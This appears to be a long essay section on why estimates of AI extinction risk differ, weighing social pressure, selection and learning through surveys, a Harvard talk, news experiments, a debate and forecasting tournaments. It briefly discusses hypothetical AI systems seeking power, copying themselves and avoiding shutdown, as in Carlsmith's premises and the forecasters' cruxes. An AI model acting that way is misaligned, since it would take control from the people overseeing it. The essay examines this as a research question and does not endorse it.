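### Trust, and pressure in the other direction

Adopting a colleague's estimate is often sensible. Most people believe the Earth's core is hot because geologists say so. A new safety researcher who has read three papers probably does better to start from the average estimate of people who have read three hundred than from her own first guess. This only works if some of those people formed their views independently, and if they notice when the evidence changes. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* adds that shared assumptions within a group aren't always bad, because the world needs serious work based on several different assumptions, and people tend to work in groups.

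People who don't worry about AI face social pressure too. Someone who works at a machine learning company has colleagues who are proud of what they build, and an employer who would rather hear that it is safe. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, academics long dismissed work on existential risk from AI as fringe, which is part of why safety researchers built their own intellectual community. A doctoral student who thought the risk was 15% had good reason to keep that to herself if she wanted a supervisor to take her seriously.

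The gap between the estimates of safety researchers and other AI researchers may come from social pressure in both groups, so the lower estimates are not necessarily what people would give without that pressure. The pressures may not be equally strong. Members of a safety team discuss the risk of catastrophe constantly, while the subject may come up at an ordinary machine learning laboratory only a few times a year, which leaves less chance to enforce a norm. But the people who find the subject embarrassing greatly outnumber those who find it urgent.

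### The September 2026 statements by Anthropic staff

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation on X. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that he wrote that AI developers sincerely think the technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that many executives and senior researchers phrase things carefully in the press to sound sensible, but "I hear the same people express fear privately".

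Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. That is at least twice the median estimate AI researchers gave in 2023 for extinction or permanent disempowerment within a century. Samuel Marks, who leads the company's work on scalable oversight, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Exec Admits ‘We Do Not Yet Have A Plan’* notes that he was giving his own view, not Anthropic's. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, then said that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed (quoted by the blogger paddo in *I Agree With Jacob*, 2026).

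If Coxon is right, the number or tone researchers offer depends on who is listening, so their public estimates may not match their private ones. Contrary to the usual suspicion about socialization, the pressure he describes made people sound *less* worried, because they wanted outsiders to think them sensible.

There is little evidence for this. Open Magazine's *'AI could kill us all'* (2026) points out that nobody can independently verify what executives say in private. Hubinger and Marks confirmed that people at the company are worried, but they did so in public posts, which can't show whether private views differ from public ones.

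High numbers were also already public. Amodei had told Axios the year before that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". The main change in September may have been the audience. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* says that inside a laboratory a 10% estimate can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while the public hears it as it would hear Boeing's head of safety announce a one-in-ten chance of disaster. A newcomer to a laboratory may pick up this way of talking along with a belief. If someone who would once have said "I really don't know" learns to say "10%", a survey will record the change as a rise in worry.

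The time frame also changed. Coxon's sentence was about the end of the decade, and Hubinger's was about the next ten years, to 2036. A summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* applied the 10% to "this decade".

Critics suspected a commercial motive, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, told the BBC that the posts shocked her but that some of it might be PR, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropic-chefen*, a Swedish news report. A commercial motive fits Coxon poorly, since he left two months before his shares would have vested, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports. Hubinger still worked there, but he had also written that the company did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe, which would be odd if he meant to promote it. Investors might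 be impressed by a product's power or put off by its dangers, so a commercial motive could lead staff to either overstate or understate the risk.

It is just as hard to say where the worry came from. Anthropic's staff see models before the public does, so their estimates may rest on evidence that outsiders lack. Selection may also have played a part, since Coxon said he joined Anthropic partly for its reputation for safety. Or people may have become worried by working with worried colleagues. Marks's remark about seniority is consistent with all three explanations, because senior staff tend to have seen more and stayed longer, and they also had the most influence over what everyone else considers normal. A handful of people chose to speak, and an employee who puts the risk at 1% had little reason to join them.

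### Before and after a change of job

Clusters of high and low estimates at different workplaces would be the easiest sign of socialization to find but the least conclusive, because worried people may choose to work with others who are worried. Changes in people's estimates after they join a workplace would be stronger evidence.

Suppose two doctoral students both put the probability of AI catastrophe at 8%. One joins a safety team whose average estimate is 25%, and the other joins a product team whose average is 2%. If colleagues shape estimates, the students' estimates should move apart over the next two years, and estimates within each team should become more alike. If only selection is at work, both students should still say 8%. If learning drives the changes, estimates should follow what the students read, so a student on the product team who studies the same papers should move about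 as far as the one on the safety team. A fall in the product team student's estimate would be especially informative, because it would be hard to explain by exposure to arguments for danger.

If people adopt the estimates of those around them, their own estimates should shift when a respected colleague announces a new number, even if the colleague gives no new argument. If they do this because they fear disapproval, their signed answers should also differ from their anonymous ones.

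If this explanation is right, people who leave a workplace should change their estimates again, moving toward those of their new colleagues. Changing jobs wouldn't by itself make an argument they had understood less convincing. To test this, researchers would need people's estimates from before they joined, while they were there, and a year or more after they left. They would also need people who left for reasons unrelated to AI, such as the end of a contract or a partner's new job, because someone who resigns after ceasing to believe in the danger, or coming to fear it more, changed their mind before leaving.

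## Estimates before and after a talk, an article or a debate

A talk or an article separates the effect of arguments from that of colleagues better than a new job does, because people can take in the arguments without gaining new colleagues. Researchers can ask a group for estimates, present the arguments, and ask the same people again. Estimates should rise, most of all among newcomers, if people learn from the arguments, but the average should not change if people with high estimates are simply more likely to study AI risk.

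### A book talk at Harvard

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a public lecture at Harvard University on March 11, 2026, to about 180 people. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then interviewed him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin had collected counterarguments from colleagues and people in AI safety. For example, he asked whether large language models might be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing.

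In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares report the audience's estimates before and after a talk that one of them gave. Attendees answered the same questions anonymously online both times. For the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment, they chose one of seven ranges: under 5%, 5–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80%, 80–95% or above 95%. Kestin and Soares used the middle of each range to calculate averages. A move from 39% to 41% therefore counts as a rise of 20 points, and a move from 41% to 59% counts as no change.

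Attendees also had to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention", which can make a large difference to their answers. Someone might put the risk at 50% if nobody intervenes and at 5% if governments do. If she thinks there is a 60% chance that governments will intervene, her overall estimate is 23%, but she should answer 50% to the Harvard question.

Among the 89 people whose answers Kestin and Soares could match across both surveys, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, although 54 of the 89 chose the same range both times. After the event, attendees also said how much they had heard about the arguments before that day.

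| Heard about the arguments before | People | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |
| All | 89 | 33% | 61% | 7% | +6 |

The total includes one person who had heard nothing at all.

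The learning explanation predicts this pattern, with the largest rises among those who had the most to learn. The fall among the self-described experts comes from two people. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have found questions such as the one about language models more compelling, but two people are too few to support any theory.

The paper gives a likelihood ratio of 512 to 1 for the rise among people who had heard only a little. All nine who changed their estimates raised them, and the chance of nine coin tosses all landing heads is 1 in 512. So the rise was almost certainly not random, but the ratio doesn't show what caused it. It would be the same if the nine had raised their estimates to please the speaker.

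Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who have just heard a talk about extinction may feel pressure to report a higher risk, and that anonymity reduces this pressure but does not remove it. Such pressure could also explain why newcomers changed their estimates most, since they had no settled opinion. Forty people answered the first survey but not the second. If some left early because they found Soares unconvincing, the average rise among all attendees was smaller than six points.

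Newcomers' confidence in their answers also rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole group. People whose estimates rose tended to gain confidence, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign that they had really updated their beliefs. But Koehler found that merely imagining a possibility also raises confidence, so the gain doesn't show whether people learned something or only imagined it.

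### Why well-read attendees arrived no more worried

Before the talk, people who had heard a great deal about AI risk gave roughly the same estimates as people who had heard little. If learning the arguments explains why an hour-long talk raises a newcomer's estimate by 12 points, people who had already spent many hours on those arguments should have arrived with higher estimates.

The sample may have been too small to show a link. In the corrected figures from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the correlation between thinking a lot about the subject and giving an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 10% chance is about 0.07. A sample of 89 people would miss a correlation that weak about nine times in ten.

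Another explanation is that the people in the room were not typical of people with the same amount of knowledge. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 adults, 200 have read about AI risk and 800 haven't. Half of the readers are worried, compared with a fifth of the non-readers. An author gives a talk there with an alarming title. A tenth of both the worried and the unworried readers attend, because the subject interests them. A tenth of the worried non-readers attend too, but only one in forty of the unworried non-readers, who have little reason to spend an evening on it.

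| | Readers | Non-readers |
|---|---|---|
| People in the town | 200 | 800 |
| Worried people in the town | 100 (50%) | 160 (20%) |
| People at the talk | 20 | 32 |
| Worried people at the talk | 10 (50%) | 16 (50%) |

In the town, readers are two and a half times as likely as non-readers to be worried. At the talk, the two groups are equally likely to be worried, because the non-readers who came are mostly unlike those who stayed at home. A survey of the audience would find no link between reading and worry, despite the strong link in the town.

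The Harvard audience looks unusual. Before the event, 93% of the 89 agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. AI improved a lot between those surveys and the talk, so some of the gap may be a real change in opinion. But newcomers to the subject rarely start near 50%. In a late 2022 study, before seeing any material, 500 Americans and Dutch people put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a century at 13.5% on average.

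The example holds whether reading made the town's readers worried or worried people became readers, so it doesn't help distinguish learning from selection. But it means the lack of a link at Harvard is weak evidence against either.

People who had already heard the arguments several times might have become more worried each time and then drifted back, which would fit the learning explanation less well. After the talk, the less people had previously heard, the higher their estimates tended to be, the reverse of the pattern in surveys of AI researchers. If those estimates had lasted, a single evening would have left newcomers more worried than people who had followed the subject for years. It seems more likely that some newcomers' estimates fell again within weeks.

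### Articles, videos and headlines

The late-2022 study was the first of two by the Existential Risk Observatory, an organization that tries to raise public awareness of threats to humanity's survival. Ten groups of 50 people each read an article or watched a video, and the average estimate across all the groups rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. In April 2023, the organization repeated the study with 350 Americans and seven new items. It also asked people to rate their concern from 0 to 10.

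| Item | Rise in average estimate (points) | Rise in concern (0–10 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| *Time* article calling for AI development to be shut down | 11 | 1.3 |
| CNBC video with the AI researcher Gary Marcus | 9 | 1.3 |
| CNN video with Stuart Russell | 9 | 1.5 |
| *The Economist*, on how to stop AI "going rogue" | about 8 | 1.5 |
| Fox News video of the White House responding to concerns | about 8 | 0.7 |
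| *Time* article on why uncontrollable AI looks more likely | about 4 | 1.3 |
| Fox News article quoting an AI "godfather" | about 4 | 0.9 |

Every item raised the average estimate, but the size of the rise had no obvious connection to the strength of the argument. The White House video raised estimates about twice as much as a long article arguing that AI may become uncontrollable, yet it raised concern the least. With 50 people per item, a few large changes can move an average by several points. The organization found that the median rose least for four items, including the CNN and White House videos, so a minority of people probably account for much of the rise in those averages.

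Neither study had a control group, so some of the rise may come from asking people twice. Participants who answer a question about extinction, watch a video about it, and then answer the same question again can easily guess which answer the researchers hope for.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, report three randomized experiments that avoid this problem. A total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain saw one of three sets of headlines or none. One set was about catastrophe, one about present-day harms such as bias and misinformation, and one about the benefits of AI. Each set had five headlines with short opening texts. The headlines were real, but the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the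 content differed.

Participants who saw the catastrophe headlines rated AI as more capable of causing existential harm than the control group did. The difference was 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale, the difference was 0.31 and no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they had run. Headlines were assigned at random, so self-selection can't explain the difference. Influence from colleagues can't explain it either, because people took part online.

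It is less clear that the participants learned anything. Five headlines contain hardly any argument, and their effect may be closer to that of imagining a Carter victory. In the first experiment, the catastrophe headlines also raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause ordinary harms, such as bias, by 0.18 points. A generally darker mood would produce that result, though the effect was weaker in the third experiment. Hoes and Gilardi also came to suspect that the rating mixed up how likely a harm is with how serious it would be.

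In the second half of the survey for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field randomly assigned each AI expert one of four short readings. Three were warnings: an excerpt by Stuart Russell about alignment, a well-known essay on dangerous technologies by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and part of *Situational Awareness*, a dramatic account of near-term AI progress by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a WIRED article about preventing malicious use of AI, which didn't mention extinction. The experts rated their agreement with the same nine statements before and after reading.

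Readers became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and responses to the WIRED article were much like responses to the warnings. This suggests part of any small before-and-after rise is unrelated to what people read, which is a reason to discount the studies without a control group. Some readers of the warnings were unmoved. One objected that "They extrapolate naively from a graph/set of datapoints".

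Field concludes that experts hold stable worldviews that a short text won't change. His data are consistent with this but can't establish it, since only 87 people got past the readings, or about 22 for each one. A comparison of groups that small could easily miss a change of a quarter of a point, which is all that Hoes and Gilardi found. Reading for less than five minutes is also a poor test of whether a careful case would persuade an expert.

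If people new to AI risk change their estimates most, talks and articles about it may affect the public less now than they did in 2023, because more people have already heard of it. When the Existential Risk Observatory asked people in December 2022 to name three events that could cause human extinction within a century, about 7% mentioned AI. By April 2023 about 12% did, and the organization's 2026 update, *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, puts awareness at about a third.

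### A debate with both sides

Nearly all of the material in these studies warned about AI, but an audience in Canada heard both sides in a debate on June 22, 2023. Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that AI research and development poses an existential threat, and Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that it doesn't. Each speaker made an opening statement and a rebuttal, followed by about 40 minutes of open discussion. The audience voted before and after, and the side that gained votes won.

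Before the debate, 92% said they might change their mind. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records that the vote for the motion fell from 67% before the debate to 64% afterwards, and counts this as a win for LeCun and Mitchell.

The change in the vote is too small to mean much. Von Wendt (2023) reports in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* that the voting system failed at the end and the organizers collected the second vote by email. Nobody knows how many people replied, and those who did may differ from those who voted in the hall. The first announced result was 61%, which the organizers later corrected to 64%. Von Wendt thinks the threat is real and had expected Bengio and Tegmark to win easily.

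A notice from Munk Debates (2023) reports that "only 3 percent" of the audience changed their opinions, but the vote counts show only the net change. If 20 people in a hundred had switched to LeCun and Mitchell's side and 17 had switched the other way, the swing would still be three points, although 37 people had changed their minds. The vote is also of little use for measuring changes in probabilities, since someone whose estimate fell from 40% to 15% could reasonably call AI an existential threat both times.

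Even so, the result is some evidence against the claim that people naturally become more worried as they hear more. A majority of this audience already accepted that the danger was real, heard two of the most distinguished advocates of that view, and on balance moved slightly away from it. Unlike at Harvard, half of the speakers argued the other side.

Von Wendt thinks the sceptics had an advantage because almost everyone already knows their points, such as that people have always feared new technology, while arguments about how an AI might behave take longer to explain. That may be true of a debate, in which speakers have a few minutes each. But familiar points can also be less persuasive. One commenter on his post, who otherwise sided with LeCun and Mitchell, moved toward Bengio during the debate, mostly because the sceptics made only points he already knew and agreed with. The newer arguments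 had more effect on him, as the learning explanation predicts, but he is only one person.

### Long conversations with AI researchers

Most of these studies ended with the event, but Vael Gates followed up with participants months later. In February and March 2022, Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each, including 92 chosen from people who had submitted papers to two leading machine learning conferences. The interviews included two arguments for concern: that highly intelligent systems won't do exactly what their designers intended, and that they will have an incentive to avoid being shut off.

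Of the 97 researchers, 55 said at some point that the first argument was valid. Thirty of those 55 had never heard of AI alignment. People who knew the term were only a little more likely to accept the argument, so not knowing the field was not a large obstacle once someone had explained the problem. The researchers were less willing to believe that the relevant kind of AI would ever exist. Thirty of the 97 said at some point that it wouldn't, though nine of these later gave a date by which it might.

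Five or six months later, 51% of the researchers said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. Because 95% responded to the follow-up, these figures don't just reflect the researchers who enjoyed the interview. This is the best available sign that an hour of argument can have a lasting effect on AI researchers.

Gates didn't ask for a probability of catastrophe before and after the interviews. A "lasting effect" could be greater worry, greater confidence that the worry is mistaken, or knowing that the field exists. During the interviews, 24 of the 58 people asked said they had changed their mind about something, but Gates tended not to ask those who seemed unlikely to say yes. Researchers who had spent an hour with a courteous interviewer may also not have wanted to report that it made no difference.

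The interview format may explain why Gates's interviewees seemed more open than Field's experts. An interviewer can find out what someone doubts and respond to it, while an essay writer has to guess. But adapting to each person also makes it harder to know what persuaded people, since no two of them heard quite the same case.

### From an hour to years of study

A person who has studied AI risk for five years has met far more arguments than fit into an hour, but the Harvard result can't simply be multiplied to estimate their effect, since ten talks at 12 points each would take a newcomer from 5% to 125%. If the first talk added 12 points and each later one added half as much as the one before, the total rise would never exceed 24 points. That would still be much larger than the gap between AI researchers who have thought a lot about the subject and those who have thought little. The Harvard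 figures fit some decline of this kind, but they compare different people, so they can't show that any one person's gains would shrink.

These experiments are a weaker guide to whether long study raises or lowers people's estimates than to how much it changes them. An experiment that uses a talk by a worried author measures only the effect of hearing a worried author. None of the experiments described here included an essay arguing that the danger is small. Hoes and Gilardi's positive headlines were about the benefits of AI, and someone can believe both that AI will cure cancer and that it will cause a catastrophe. To test which side has the stronger case, researchers could randomly assign newcomers to read the best essay on one side or the other, and compare how far each essay moves them. If the two essays moved people equally far in opposite directions, the effect of years of study would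 depend mainly on which authors someone chose to read.

How long an effect lasts matters just as much. In its first study, the Existential Risk Observatory cited earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted, but it didn't contact its own participants again. If a talk raises someone's estimate from 10% to 20% and half of the rise lasts, her estimate a month later will be 15%, and a researcher who surveys her only right after the talk will measure twice the lasting effect. Someone who works in the field hears the arguments again before the effect fades, so her estimate could stay at 20% even if each exposure has only a temporary effect.

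A course lasting several months would come closer to real study than a talk. Organizers would need to ask each student for a probability on the first day and again on the last, and to contact the students who dropped out. A survey at the end can't replace this. After one university course that runs from the basics of machine learning to AI alignment, students broadly reported in anonymous feedback that they understood more and were more aware of safety issues. They could truthfully say this whether their estimates had risen or fallen. Even with entry and exit estimates, the effect of the reading would be mixed with the influence of classmates and teachers, and most students would have chosen to enroll. Paying people to study for weeks, whatever their prior interest, deals with this self-selection.

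## Forecasters paid to study AI risk

Paying people to study AI risk is the best available way to test for self-selection, because the participants did not come to the subject out of worry. The best-known such experiments recruited superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions mostly about politics and economics, not AI.

Paying forecasters doesn't remove selection completely, because people still choose whether to accept the work, and forecasters who worry a lot about AI may already have left to work on AI safety. But superforecasters are practised at estimating the probability of uncertain events, and few of them have careers that depend on the answer. Their estimates should move toward the specialists' if people learn from the arguments, and stay about the same if selection explains the link between study time and stated probabilities.

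### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, including published AI researchers, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and think-tank researchers who study existential risk in general. They forecast the chances of disasters from AI, nuclear weapons and disease, along with many shorter-term developments. Over four stages, participants worked with a team to revise their forecasts and written reasons.

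Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 in time to pay the forecaster for it, so the institute used a method called reciprocal scoring for questions about years after 2030. As the institute and Rose Hadshar explain in a post on the AI results, participants gave their own forecast and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say. Their score depended on how well they predicted the others' answers. A participant who put the risk at 10% could still score well if she correctly guessed that most superforecasters would say less than 1%. The institute also offered bonuses to people who predicted others' views accurately and wrote persuasive reasons, so participants could earn money by explaining what they thought others had missed.

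The institute defined an AI catastrophe as AI causing the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as AI reducing the population below 5,000. The table shows the median estimates.

| Event | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
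| AI extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| AI extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The AI experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters', and four months of discussion did little to close the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that "few minds were changed", even among the most active participants. If study reliably raised estimates, the superforecasters who put in the most effort should have raised theirs the most.

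In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that participants were looking for evidence that confirmed their views, which is easier when a question won't resolve for decades and nobody risks an embarrassing mistake. They point out that strong believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. That pattern is weaker evidence of confirmation bias than it seems, because someone who sincerely expects the danger to come from much more capable machines would also give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and extreme ones for 2100. Stronger evidence is that these participants overestimated how worried other people were, a mistake that someone who mostly talks to worried colleagues could easily make.

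People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for disease and nuclear war. A general tendency to expect disaster would explain this, and so would a habit of using larger numbers for all unlikely events, but reading about AI doesn't explain why a person would worry more about nuclear weapons. Either way, some of the gap between the groups probably existed before anyone studied AI.

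The gap also depended on which event people considered. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked some of the participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labor or cause a similarly profound change, would arrive by 2070. On this assumption, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was 1%, compared with 0.225% without it, and the experts' median was 6% instead of 2%. The experts' median was therefore six times the superforecasters' instead of nine times. For extinction by 2200, still assuming AGI by 2070, the superforecasters' median was 3% and the experts' was 7%, just over twice as high. Only about 20 AI experts answered, and the institute defined extinction less precisely than it had in the tournament, but the superforecasters seem to have doubted the timing more than the possibility.

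Superforecasters gave low estimates but did not dismiss AI risk. When asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

### Eighty hours on AI risk

Critics thought the tournament was a poor test. Scott Alexander, who had put the chance of AI causing extinction at 33%, argued in *The Extinction Tournament* on Astral Codex Ten that many participants had barely encountered the arguments before, and that even a smart person couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions.

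The institute responded with a smaller, more intensive project in April and May 2023, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). They recruited 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" participants. Staff at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds AI safety work and paid for this project, recommended some of the concerned group. The rest came from a wider search for AI safety researchers and researchers who knew AI well.

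The sceptics read material on AI risk, including a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, who argues that AI could make this the most important century in history. They questioned AI risk specialists from Google DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency in three one-hour sessions. Every two weeks, each sceptic had a video call with a member of the other group, and the two tried to summarize each other's views. Moderators led most of the calls, about 35 in all. The institute paid participants by the hour for up to ten hours a week, and some kept working after the paid hours ran out.

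Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse in which the world economy or population stayed at a tiny fraction of its present size for at least a million years.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| People | 11 | 11 |
| Median hours spent | 80 | 31 |
| Median estimate before | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median estimate after | 0.12% | 20% |
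| Mean estimate before | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean estimate after | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Raised their estimate | 5, and another who corrected a typo | 0 |
| Lowered their estimate | 4 | 6 |

The sceptics' median estimate rose slightly and their mean fell slightly. Moving from 0.1% to 20% requires multiplying the odds by about 250. Five independent arguments, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would be enough. Two months of reading and debate multiplied the median sceptic's odds by about 1.2.

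That is similar to the change after the Harvard event, a factor of about 1.3 in odds. The Harvard result looks much larger because a small change in odds moves an estimate near 50% by several percentage points but barely moves one near zero. Neither group's estimates changed by nearly as much as the gap between a typical outsider's estimate and a typical safety researcher's.

The concerned group changed their estimates by more percentage points than the sceptics did, but mostly not because of the sceptics. Of the six people who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4. One gave no reason. Another had reconsidered how often other species died out after humans appeared, and the sixth now thought AI was more likely to take over without causing an existential catastrophe as the project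 defined it.

The project wasn't a clean test of learning, because every sceptic it recruited had put AI extinction below 1% in the 2022 tournament. This excluded any superforecaster whom the arguments had already moved to 5%, for example. If the arguments had convinced 20 of 80 superforecasters in 2022, a follow-up with only the other 60 would probably find that the arguments persuade almost no one. The tournament results suggest that few people were persuaded, so this selection probably doesn't explain the whole outcome. But the 80 hours are better evidence of how hard it is to persuade committed sceptics than of what a typical outsider would conclude.

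### What each side said would change its mind

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked participants to look for "cruxes", events that could happen by 2030 and would change their estimates. Participants and organizers came up with about 250 ideas and turned the best into precise questions. For each question, participants forecast whether the event would happen and what their estimate of existential catastrophe would be if it did. The institute then calculated what their estimate would be if it didn't.

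| Event by 2030 | Sceptics' median if it happens | Sceptics' median if not | Concerned median if it happens | Concerned median if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 0.1% | 25% | 22.8% |
| Superforecasters as a group change their views on AI risk | 1% | 0.02% | 28% | 16.7% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their views on AI risk | 0.1% | 0.1% | 6% | 32.4% |
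| Major powers go to war | 0.2% | 0.12% | 40% | 18.9% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 0.12% | 0.1% | 20% | 23.8% |

The testers in the top row would be METR, an organization that checks AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group. Whether they would find these abilities by 2030 was one of the strongest cruxes, because a positive finding would multiply the median sceptic's estimate by ten, while years without one would reassure the concerned group a little. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would narrow the disagreement between a typical pair by only about 5% on average, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The sceptics put the chance of a positive finding at only 1%, and the concerned group put it at 25%.

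The sceptics generally didn't find theoretical arguments persuasive but would respond to demonstrations. More reading wouldn't remove this disagreement over what counts as evidence. A sceptic who gives almost no weight to reasoning about machines that don't exist yet won't be moved much by a longer and better argument, but might be moved by a machine that resists shutdown.

The most informative question for the sceptics was whether other superforecasters would change their views. For the concerned group, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether alignment researchers would change theirs. By the sceptics' own account, a sceptic's estimate could vary fiftyfold depending on what other superforecasters came to think. Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely explanation is that participants trust their peers' reasoning and would take a change of mind as a sign of surprising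 new evidence, though participants may instead want to agree with their peers. Either way, a forecaster who studies AI risk for 80 hours while her fellow superforecasters stay at 0.1% has a reason to stay there too.

### Where in the argument they disagree

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, had superforecasters review Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI and estimate the probabilities of its premises. These estimates show which part of the argument a person doubts, which a single probability of catastrophe doesn't. The superforecasters also answered three questions about when AGI would arrive and one about the chance of an existential catastrophe from AGI that escapes human control. Carlsmith published each forecaster's probabilities, with links to the individual reviews, in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

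Carlsmith's own numbers show how such an argument works. He gave these probabilities, each assuming the ones before it, for developments by 2070:

- It becomes possible and affordable to build advanced AI systems that plan and understand their situation (65%).
- There are strong incentives to build and use them (80%).
- Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways turn out to be much harder to build than systems that do but still look useful (40%).
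- Some of the systems in use then seek power in ways that do enormous damage, such as more than $1 trillion (65%).

Together these come to about 14%, and the remaining steps, in which people permanently lose control, lower this to the 5% he gave at the time. A forecaster who thinks each of the four premises is half as likely gets about 0.8% instead of 14%. Four moderate disagreements can therefore produce a gap as wide as the one between superforecasters and AI experts, even if everyone understands the argument.

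Several sceptics in the 2023 project argued that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out. One of the concerned participants, whom the institute calls Yael, agreed that extinction "looks conjunctive", meaning that it requires many things to happen together, but made the same point about survival. If people have to get four things right to be safe, and have a 90% chance at each, they will get all four right only about 66% of the time. A forecaster who lists the steps to disaster will tend to give a lower probability of catastrophe than one who lists the conditions for safety, and studying the subject for longer doesn't settle which list to start from.

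The two groups in the 2023 project gave similar probabilities that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100, with a median of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned group. They disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, whether an advanced AI could kill everyone, how well society would respond, and how soon AI would be far more capable than people. The median date for AI to displace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics.

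The two groups' answers were closer when the institute asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of outcomes, including the loss of half the population or very low human well-being. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30% and the concerned group 40%. For the period before 2100, the gap remained large even for disasters short of extinction. The sceptics gave a median probability of 1% that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity by then, and the concerned group gave 32%.

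### Did they study enough?

The simplest interpretation of these results is that careful people without a prior worry looked at the arguments, understood them and weren't convinced, which favors the selection explanation. At the end of the 2023 project, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and the sceptics' account of the concerned position closely matched what the concerned group had written. One sceptic, whom the institute calls Blake, even complained of the sceptics' "smug dismissiveness" about instrumental convergence when presenting the concerned side. But the sceptics remained unmoved in their own arguments. Another sceptic, Gus, objected to risk assessments based on thought experiments instead of evidence. Blake thought the concerned group spent too much time "in silos that lack ideological diversity", which is the socialization explanation.

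Many people who took part in the 2022 tournament blame the format instead. One wrote in a comment on the institute's announcement that a single early forecast on a pandemic question took about 90 minutes. At that rate, answering all 172 questions in the tournament would take more than 250 hours, and AI risk was only one of several subjects. The same participant usually waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten the question by then. This participant also thought teammates' notes looked hastily written, and described the team as "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". Another participant doubted that comment threads suited such a complicated subject and wished for calls. A third wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn.

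Experts were also less prepared to defend their views than the label "expert" suggests. Peter McCluskey, who took part, wrote that he had spent so long on LessWrong that he had mostly forgotten that intelligent people could think recent AI progress was hype, and he was unprepared to explain why he disagreed. He also noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. Damien Laird, another participant, saw comments and messages dwindle as the tournament went on. Rosenberg and colleagues quote both men to explain why they ran the second project.

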